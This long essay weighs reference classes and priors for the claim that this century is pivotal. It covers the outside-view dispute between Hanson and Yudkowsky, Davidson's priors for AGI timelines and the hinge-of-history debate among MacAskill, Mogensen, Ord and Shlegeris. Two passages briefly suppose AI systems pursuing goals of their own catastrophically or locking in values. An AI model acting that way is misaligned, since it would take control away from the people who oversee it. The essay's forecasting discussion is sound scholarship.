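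The expert had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, although he knew about the other teams. He had taken the inside view, estimating from the details of the case. Kahneman's question made him take the outside view, estimating from the record of similar cases. The outside view is often more accurate because plans leave out the illnesses, quarrels and lost funding that people don't expect, while the time earlier projects took already includes such delays.

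Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, recounts experiments with the same result. Planning their Christmas shopping in detail made people's forecasts worse. Those who did so expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished it one day before, which was when they said they usually finished such essays.

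### One case, many classes

The students could compare an essay with their earlier essays, but most cases have no obvious set of comparisons. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, whether he should go depends on which of the two groups we compare him with.

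Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Figures for Englishmen with consumption would not solve it for Smith's doctor, because Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history. Each detail the doctor adds makes the class more like Smith but leaves fewer people in it, until it contains only Smith and there is no record of past cases to use.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects nearly every informative theory of probability, not just theories that define probability as a frequency. He thought treating all probabilities as conditional could dissolve part of the problem. Smith has one probability of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two do not conflict. But Hájek conceded that this does not settle which probability someone should use to make a decision. Someone who says that "the base rate"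 for claims like Karnofsky's is low has the same difficulty, because she has picked one of many base rates.

### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, disagreed about how far to trust such comparisons. In 2008 Hanson forecast the next great change in economic growth based on the previous ones. He warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next change as an exception, like those investors made when they decided the old rules did not apply to internet companies. He thought people prefer the inside view partly because it lets them show off what they know.

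Yudkowsky answered that the experiments don't support this use of the outside view. A student's next essay will differ from the earlier ones about as much as they differ from one another, and it will have much the same causes. An AI system that improves itself differs from the invention of farming far more than one essay differs from another.

A LessWrong user named taw put belief in a coming AI revolution in the same class as beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that such beliefs had never come true. Hanson classed it with past jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's class with one of its own, and the exchange doesn't settle who is right. He said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human design, and would conclude that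 anyone who expects things to go on as before will look foolish. He preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought Yudkowsky's key concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", had not earned much trust, and that their defenders should look at how well other people had done with them.

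I think Yudkowsky was right that experiments on essays and shopping do not show that three or four events spread over hundreds of millions of years make a good reference class. But I think Hanson was right about the concepts, because the same experiments show that people can become more confident and less accurate as they add details, and Yudkowsky had no record to show that reasoning about self-improving AI avoids this problem. Making vaguer predictions does not help much either, since they are hard to get wrong.

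Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and finding a claim too weird, and he guessed that only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class. Kahneman's curriculum example doesn't justify doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. A sceptic who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" should therefore be able to name the past cases she means and say how many turned out each way.

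### Failed prophecies

Sceptics most often have in mind predictions of an imminent end or golden age. William Miller, an American preacher, persuaded tens of thousands of people that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers then settled on 22 October 1844. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme promising that a communist society would be largely complete by 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions in that decade, but harvests grew faster than the population and the catastrophe he described did not happen.

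Ehrlich's prediction is the most troubling of these for Karnofsky. Unlike Miller, who relied on the Book of Daniel, Ehrlich was a scientist who used real population figures and a plausible mechanism. He was wrong because he underestimated how much farmers and plant breeders would respond. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's feedback loop can ask what response Karnofsky might have underestimated, such as governments restricting AI or electricity shortages. That would be a specific objection, which Karnofsky could answer.

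Getting a probability from the class is harder. If a sceptic counts 100 failed prophecies and no successes, a standard formula, Laplace's rule, gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. But Miller's followers set several dates, and many prophets copied one another. If the 100 predictions came from only five independent movements, the same formula gives 1 in 7. The sceptic also has to leave out predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be around to record a success.

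The class also consists of predictions, while Karnofsky's claim is about an event. Farming and industry transformed the world, though hardly anyone predicted it. The failed prophecies show that a prophet's confidence is poor evidence, but readers can't use them to set a prior probability for a pivotal century.

### Warnings that people file elsewhere

Books collect failed prophecies, but a warning that proves right usually becomes part of the history of its subject. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. People read about these warnings in books on chemistry and physics,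 so they seldom think of them when asked how often warnings of disaster come true.

Moving correct warnings into other categories can greatly change a base rate. Suppose that 5 of 100 grave warnings were right, and that people later moved 4 of those 5 into other categories. Anyone who counts the remaining 96 will find 1 success and report a base rate of about 1 percent instead of 5. Warnings that people act on also distort the rate. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that Molina and Rowland had studied. If they had acted before any ozone hole appeared, the warning might now look like a false alarm.

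Including successful warnings does not remove the doubt about Karnofsky's claim, however, because broadening the class to fit them makes its members less like his claim about this century. Molina and Rowland, for example, described one chemical process that other laboratories could check, and the damage they predicted was far smaller than the end of human control over world events.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

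Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is used throughout the economy and leads to further inventions, as steam, electricity and computers did. Electric motors took several decades to make American factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around a single steam engine.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this pattern in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as people build applications and then organisations slowly adopt them. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They argue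 that safety limits how fast anyone can adopt new methods where mistakes could do serious harm.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious users. Hospitals had been slow to buy tools for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. The group also thinks that AI laboratories, governments and armies matter most for its own forecast, and laboratories can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

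This too is a dispute about a reference class, since each side has chosen the adopters who support its forecast. How quickly hospitals adopt AI is a sensible guide to how soon it will change medicine, but it is little help in predicting whether AI will soon automate AI research, which an explosion in progress depends on. Slow adoption is also compatible with a pivotal century, because even if AI took 40 years to spread, roughly as long as electricity did, it could still transform the economy well before 2100.

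In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages, with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930 when the amounts became larger. The Roots of Progress explains that the last two breaks fit the spread of railways and electric power. Philippon briefly suggests that a break has about a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of happening in any year. At that rough rate, the chance of at least one more between 2027 and 2100 is 31 to 52 percent. But such a break would resemble those of 1830 and 1930, which made people much richer and left them in charge of the world. This reference class therefore makes it quite likely that the century will be important, but not that it will be pivotal.

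### Jumps in the growth of the world economy

Hanson's class consists of much larger breaks. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world product over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the data well. World product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the period before. In 2008 he added the growth in animal brain size. The table gives his doubling times, as Yudkowsky reports them, and the speed-ups they imply.

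| Growth mode | Began around | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 270 times |
| Industry | AD 1730 | 15 years by now | 57 times |

At the present rate of one doubling every 15 years, output takes about 120 years, or eight doublings, to grow by a factor of a few hundred. Industry has already lasted longer than that, and Hanson wrote in *Flexible Law Wins* that another transition is overdue by this measure. He expected one within a century or so. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, quoted by Econlib (2008), he predicted that growth would speed up by between 60 and 250 times, after which the economy would double every week to month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of between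 three weeks and three months. Either rate would be stranger than almost anything a typical futurist has predicted.

So an outside view can support Karnofsky as easily as count against him. Hanson's version is fragile, though, because it rests on three speed-ups in growth, only two of which happened in a human economy. He wrote in 2000 that the pattern only ["weakly suggests"](Hanson) a new growth mode within a century.

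The number and size of the jumps also depend on how one draws the curve. In *1960* (2019), a post on his blog *Slate Star Codex*, Scott Alexander treated the same history as one smooth acceleration. On such a curve, each doubling of output takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. A Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian could each have extended the trend and placed that date in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960, however, doubling times stopped falling.

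A sceptic can cite this as a trend that held for thousands of years and failed shortly before its most dramatic prediction was due. Karnofsky can reply that slower population growth broke the feedback loop he describes and that AI would restart it. Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives a similar cause. Factories can double their stock of machines within weeks or months, but new workers take far longer to raise, so machines that replaced almost all workers could let the economy double every month or so. If this account is right, it supports the forecast better than three past jumps do, but it is an inside view and needs its own evidence.

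### Research programmes and Laplace's rule

AI researchers have been trying to build a machine with general intelligence for decades, so one could also compare them with other people pursuing difficult goals. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long and how hard the researchers had tried without success. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

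He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace illustrated with sunrises. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all n trials have failed, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

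Davidson counted each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually considered the start of the field of AI, as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the formula gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and a 16/81, or 20 percent, chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036. The table shows how the results change with a different starting date or unit.

| Counting from | Unit of trial | Failures by the end of 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
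|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Year | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 1956 | Month | 768 | 192 | 20% |
| 1956 | One researcher's work for a year | All work so far | About 2.5 times as many | 71% |
| 2000 | Year | 20 | 16 | 43% |
| 1800 | Year | 220 | 16 | 7% |
| 5000 BC | Year | About 7,000 | 16 | 0.2% |

Several of these starting dates are defensible. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000, and people have tried to save themselves work since before 5000 BC. Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference here, but counting researchers' work instead of time makes a large difference, because Davidson expected the field to grow quickly.

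The rule also gives absurd results for the field's early years. It implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent. Ambitious projects rarely succeed at once, so the starting chance should be much lower.

Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50 percent with a chance of 1 in N, choosing N by looking at other cases. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is m/(N + n + m − 1). With N = 300, this gives a chance of 16/379, or about 4 percent, by 2036. The starting date now matters less, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from 64 years of failure. Starting in 2000 raises the figure only to 4.8 percent.

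He used four reference classes to choose N. The table shows the resulting probabilities for 2036. Karnofsky's claim is about the whole century, so the table also shows what the same formula gives for 2100.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields, lowest value | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, cautious estimate | 1 in 300 | 4% | 18% |
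| The same, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% | 41% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 9% | At most 33% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 8% | At most 29% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% | 26% |

Davidson considered the ambitious research goals most relevant. He listed 11 successes, with a median wait of 75 years, and tried to correct for having chosen successful fields. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He counted only two transformative developments, and neither may be as large as AGI. He called all four arguments weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

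Davidson estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100, after including versions that count researchers' work and computing power, and a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible. His low and high estimates for 2100 were 5 and 35 percent. AGI and transformative AI differ slightly, but if we treat them as the same, going from Davidson's 20 percent to Karnofsky's two-thirds raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1. To justify that increase, the specific evidence about AI would need a likelihood ratio of 8, which is large but far from impossible.

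The method leaves out such evidence by design. Someone who repeated the Laplace calculation at the end of 2025 would count the five years in which chatbots and coding assistants came into wide use as five more failures, and would get a probability of 11/81, or 14 percent, for AGI by 2036. Davidson acknowledged that for some people, evidence of how close researchers are to AGI is the most important evidence. His calculation is a useful starting point, to be adjusted for that evidence. It also shows that the failures so far cannot be the main reason for putting the probability below about 5 percent. Anyone who puts it that low must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

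### Does any class fit extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a sound basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept estimates based on a record of similar events, such as an insurer's data on car accidents, or on an exact model, such as a poker player's model of the game. Extinction by AI has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model, so they regard the published estimates, which often differ by orders of magnitude, as personal judgements. They call the most extreme danger, AI systems pursuing goals of their own with catastrophic results, "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense.

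AI Futures Project answered that nuclear war has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. A forecaster could start from a rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but she would be foolish to keep that figure if a president announced on television that he was launching missiles.

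The group's other example was COVID-19. In a column of 3 March 2020, Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan, with "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they could not say exactly why. He said he did not know which side was wiser but was growing more concerned. The growthers were right, but the base-raters had also chosen a poor reference class. They relied on how seldom the world changes quickly, when they could have looked at new respiratory viruses that were already spreading between people, or at the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

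AI Futures Project anticipated the complaint that it had picked a pandemic warning that came true and ignored false alarms such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It replied that it was only asking people to use their best judgement instead of treating great uncertainty as a reason to feel safe. That is reasonable advice, but one pandemic cannot show how often people who predict continued growth are right.

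Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for extinction, because no past event is similar enough to base a probability on. It is weaker against the claim that this century is pivotal, which could be true without extinction. They also rely on a reference class themselves when they use electricity to predict how slowly AI will spread. This is consistent if electricity is a better guide to adoption than to extinction, as it probably is, but it means that the reference class has to be chosen for each question.

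### Choosing a class and combining several

Yudkowsky's barrel suggests testing whether the new case differs from the members of the class no more than they differ from one another. Kahneman's curriculum passes this test easily, but the claim about this century fails it for every class considered here. These classes are closer to analogies, so a forecaster should let other evidence move her far from their base rates.

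To avoid the worst abuses of reference classes, a forecaster should write down the rule for membership before she counts the results, and ask someone who disagrees with her whether the rule lets in the right cases. She should include both failures and successes, and count copies of one prediction only once. The members of the class should share whatever would make the new case succeed or fail, so research programmes are a better guide to the arrival of AGI than sermons are. Davidson also checked his method by applying it to other technologies. If fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and each had a high chance of success every year, we should expect several such revolutions a decade, which we don't see.

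When several classes remain, Davidson recommends weighting each one and then adjusting the weights for how well each fits what has happened. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving equal weight to a first-year chance of 1 in 50 and one of 1 in 300. The probability of 64 years of failure was 43 percent under the optimistic figure and 82 percent under the cautious one. She should now put about 34 percent of her weight on the optimistic figure and 66 percent on the cautious one.

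Her result also depends on how she averages. Suppose she gives transformative AI by 2100 a 1 percent chance if the claim belongs with failed prophecies, 20 percent if it belongs with research programmes and 50 percent if it belongs with Hanson's growth modes, and weights these comparisons at 40, 40 and 20 percent. The ordinary weighted average is about 18 percent, and cutting the first figure to zero would barely change it. If she instead averages the logarithms of the odds, as some forecasters do when combining opinions, she gets about 8 percent, and the result depends heavily on the figure for failed prophecies. The ordinary average is more suitable if she thinks one of the three comparisons is right but does not know which.

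## How unlikely is a pivotal century before the specific evidence is considered?

A prior can come from past cases or from counting centuries. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, only one of them can matter most, and it would be quite a coincidence if that one were ours. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, developed this idea into the best-known argument for a very low prior.

He was answering Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who wrote in *On What Matters* (2011), "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit observed that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon have even greater power to change themselves and their successors. Parfit thought that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

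MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserted in his books that we are, without arguing for it, and describes two views that might underlie the claim. On the "Time of Perils" view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. On the "Value Lock-In" view, someone will soon invent a technology, most likely AI more capable than any human, that lets its controllers (or the AI itself) lock in their values. Karnofsky's case is closer to the Value Lock-In view.

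### What MacAskill means by "influential"

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5 percent a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor needs a strong reason to spend today.

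On this definition, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if she never tried. MacAskill says that a hunter-gatherer whose choice would have shaped the whole human future, but who could not have known it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. Karnofsky's claim is about how much the events of this century will shape the future. The century could therefore be pivotal even if people now are too ignorant to steer those events, and so have little influence in MacAskill's sense.

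### Drawing a century at random

MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that civilisation has a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, until about the time when the last stars form. That chance alone gives it an expected future of 100 million years, or a million centuries, so he set the prior for this century being the most influential at about one in a million. He got one in 100,000 when he counted only the first tenth of that time, since later centuries have less future left to affect.

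His reasoning follows from the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, a person should reason, before looking at the specific evidence, as if she had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Similarly, someone in Scotland should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there.

In the published chapter, MacAskill counts people instead of centuries and asks whether we are among the million most influential people ever. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a million trillion, which he compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is one in 100 million.

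Raising a probability from one in a million (odds of 1 to 999,999) to 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111,000. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments about superintelligence are informal, and few outsiders have examined them closely. He finds it hard to see why they should count for more than a good trial.

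The comparison makes the task look a little harder than it is, because the ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply. Eleven pieces, each only as strong as that one trial, would give a combined ratio of about 177,000. But the arguments for a pivotal century overlap too much to count as eleven independent pieces.

### Why the belief looks suspicious

Very improbable things happen all the time. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards sees an order that had a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and she is right to believe that it occurred. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a result like this "fishy", meaning that another explanation that isn't wildly improbable itself would make the result likely.

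MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time is suspicious because bad reasoning would often produce it. People notice what is happening around them more than the distant past or the future. Those who, like him, want governments to do more about extinction risks also have a motive to believe that the risks are large. As an example of the first tendency, he cites Li Si, who advised the ruler of Qin in ancient China to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The conquest succeeded. The dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but emperors went on ruling China for some two thousand years.

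MacAskill's 2019 post also gives a numerical version. If people at the hinge of history would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and people in other centuries would see such evidence 1 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100. That raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000. He considers 1 percent cautious because it amounts to one misleading century in the past 10,000 years, and people could have thought they were at the hinge during the rise of Christianity or Islam, the Reformation, the industrial revolution or the world wars.

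This is the strongest part of his case, and anyone who believes this century is pivotal should want to know how often similar evidence has misled people. The answer depends on how they describe the evidence. Many centuries have had evidence that "these are momentous times", but hardly any before the twentieth had evidence that "machines may soon take over scientific research". Still, every century has had something new, so novelty alone cannot make the rate of false alarms very low.

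### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's other argument doesn't need a prior. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 with some money to spend on the long-run future. This person believes that witches can summon storms and that mice arise from straw, has no idea how long humanity might last, and thinks slavery is natural. We would rather he passed the money on to us. MacAskill says much the same, with less confidence, about people in 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, then people in the future will be more influential than we are.

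Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds several faults in this argument, including that it conflicts with MacAskill's other argument. It relies on the claim that we are the most influential people so far, which the self-sampling assumption in his other argument also makes very unlikely. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000.

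Calling later people more influential is also odd, because earlier people can affect them but not vice versa. MacAskill avoids this by counting much of what earlier people could do as investment, but Mogensen cannot find a clear line between investment and direct spending. For example, recruiting more altruists counts as investment, whereas shaping a religion so that its values last seems to count as direct spending.

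Mogensen's best objection is that a donor choosing between spending and saving has to compare the value of the two today. Suppose that both have risen steadily and have always been equal. Then direct spending has become more valuable over time, as MacAskill says, but the trend gives her no reason to save.

### An average that misleads

Mogensen also shows that a large expected future does not by itself imply a tiny prior. If N is the number of centuries to come, counting this one, the self-sampling assumption gives this century a chance of 1/n of being the most influential when N is n. To get the overall chance, we have to average these fractions:

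P(most influential) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

The chance that this century is the most influential of those remaining can be very different from 1/E(N), one divided by the expected number of remaining centuries. Suppose there is a 0.01 percent chance that civilisation lasts for ten billion more centuries and a 99.99 percent chance that it lasts for ten more. The expected number is about a million, but the chance that this century is the most influential is about 10 percent, because there will almost certainly be only ten.

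In a March 2020 correction to his post, MacAskill explains that he meant the combined claim that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead of us. Equal weighting does give that claim a tiny prior, but Mogensen replies that it is not what Parfit had in mind. Parfit thought our time critical partly because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's combined claim was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

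Mogensen would require only that the *expected* size of the future be enormous. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, then the prior for being among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure, and it is still small only because a million people are a small share of 7.7 billion. Similarly, a 10 percent chance that this century is the last gives at least a 10 percent chance that it is the most influential of those remaining, because it would then be the only one.

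However, nobody can get a 10 percent risk of extinction from counting. It has to come from evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, the specific evidence that a prior is supposed to leave out. Mogensen has found a mistake in the original calculation, but hasn't shown that the prior is high.

### More weight for early centuries

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments under MacAskill's post that the prior should not give every century equal weight. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, prevent any later event of the kind. If each century has some chance of such an event, the first is more likely to come early than late, so early centuries should get more weight.

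When the chance of an event per century is unknown, Ord usually estimates it with Laplace's rule or a close variant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened, Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of 1 in 2,002, and the variant Ord prefers gives about half that. He then argues for counting lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on his variant.

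The table shows what each prior would require, and what evidence of two different strengths would do to it.

| Way of setting the prior | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed for 10% | Result with a ratio of 10 | Result with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Equal weight, the first 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
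| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 222 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Ord's variant, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 4.3 | 20% | 72% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 2.1 | 34% | 84% |

Two readers who start with different priors and see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100, can end up assigning probabilities of one in 10,000 and 84 percent to this century being pivotal. Ord concluded that MacAskill's argument works only for someone firmly committed to a prior like his.

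MacAskill answered that Ord's method gives wrong results for other superlatives. It would have required the first person who ever lived to give herself a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also don't always sum to 1. If there will be exactly three people, Laplace's rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most important, which total only 3/4 even though one of the three must be the most important. The result also depends on when we start counting, as it did for Davidson.

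Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, but that he does use it where an early event rules out later ones. That seems a good answer, but it means he and MacAskill were setting priors for different claims. Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill was estimating the chance that no other time offers more influence. These claims differ because a decisive event could happen this century without anyone being able to affect it.

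Ord also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it leaves almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the coming century, whatever engineers or biologists might find. Davidson estimated a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2100. A reader who accepts that estimate, but still puts the chance that this is the most influential century at one in a million, must think the chance is at most 1 in 200,000 even if such AI arrives by then.

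But Ord's prior also has a fault, which he conceded. Laplace's rule implies that a decisive event would almost certainly have happened already, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of 2,000 centuries without one. MacAskill suggested that the absence of such an event should count against the rule. Suppose someone at the dawn of humanity gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to the theory that the decisive event was equally likely to come in any of a million centuries. After 2,000 centuries without the event, she would give Laplace's rule only 0.05 percent of her weight, and her estimate for this century would be about 1 in 800,000, close to MacAskill's figure.

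Counting lives favors Ord more. If we divide the past into 20 blocks of five billion lives, the quiet record is much less surprising. The same person would still put 4.5 percent of her weight on Laplace's rule, and her estimate for the coming block would be about 0.2 percent. Raising that to 10 percent would take a likelihood ratio of 54. The 0.2 percent is only an illustration, since smaller blocks would lower it. This is because Laplace's rule gives the first block an even chance of success, whatever its size. But the example suggests that a reader who is unsure between the two methods need not end up near either one in a million or 1 in 20.

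Carl Shulman, a researcher who had helped MacAskill with the argument, gave two reasons for favouring early times that don't depend on any such rule. One is that each person controls a smaller share of the world's resources as the population grows, and a galactic civilisation would be enormously larger than ours. The other is that an early lock-in or extinction prevents later ones. If either had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance that anything was left to decide after 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000.

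MacAskill agreed that these were powerful considerations but said they cannot make up for ignorance. If nobody knows how to affect the long-run future until computers are the size of solar systems, people before that have no influence, however few they are. Shulman's reasons also don't single out our century. He thought 1960 might have been a much better time than now for an altruist to work on long-run risks, because so few people were doing it.

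### An unusual time already

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2020 that the strange thing is how early we are. If humanity has a vast future, we are among the very first people who will ever live. He estimated that about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive now, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as living among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is the most influential should demand nearly as much evidence that we are this early. Shlegeris concluded that the counting argument gives much less reason to think that early people lack influence than to doubt that we are early. We might not be early if the future is short or if we live in a simulation of the past.

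Karnofsky (2021) makes a related argument in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, part of the Cold Takes series *The Most Important Century*. He admits that the "wildness" of claims about our special time was probably the main reason he doubted them for years, but he came to think that the alternatives are wild as well. If settling the galaxy takes 100,000 years instead of 100, and the resulting civilisation then lasts ten billion years, we still live in roughly the first hundred-thousandth of its history. Karnofsky thinks it would also be strange for a sceptic to be confident that humanity will never settle the galaxy.

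The sceptic's position seems the least wild of these. Nobody has seen any sign of a galactic civilisation, so something apparently makes them rare, and that obstacle may still lie ahead of us. Karnofsky's comparison also leaves open which early century matters most. If the decisive century is equally likely to be any of the next 1,000, this one has a one in 1,000 chance. That is a thousand times higher than one in a million, but far below the 15 to 30 percent he gives.

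His essay "This Can't Go On" narrows the period further with a calculation about economic growth, which MacAskill also uses and credits to Hanson. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles every 35 years. After 10,000 years it would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, which MacAskill puts at 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Since that is hardly possible, growth at anything like the present rate has to stop within 10,000 years. It has been going on for only a few centuries, so we live in a very brief and unusual period.

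One objection is that economic value can grow without using more matter. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50 percent over twenty years without using more energy, and he doubts that anyone can meaningfully compare economic output over such long periods. This weakens the calculation less than one might expect, because improvements in quality would have to make up the whole difference, which is a factor with dozens of zeros.

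A more serious problem is that growth could end without making this century pivotal. It could speed up until it reaches some physical limit, as Karnofsky's argument about AI suggests, but it could also collapse or fade away, and the calculation applies equally to all three outcomes. MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the richest economies is already slowing and that populations may shrink. If growth fades, later historians would find our period unusual without thinking that it decided everything after it.

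MacAskill nevertheless calls rapid growth the best argument for an influential present. If decisive technologies exist, people are more likely to find one while they are inventing things quickly. He says that anyone who sees even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10 percent chance that it falls in these 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 0.1 percent for ours. His own estimate in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called the range made-up and unstable.

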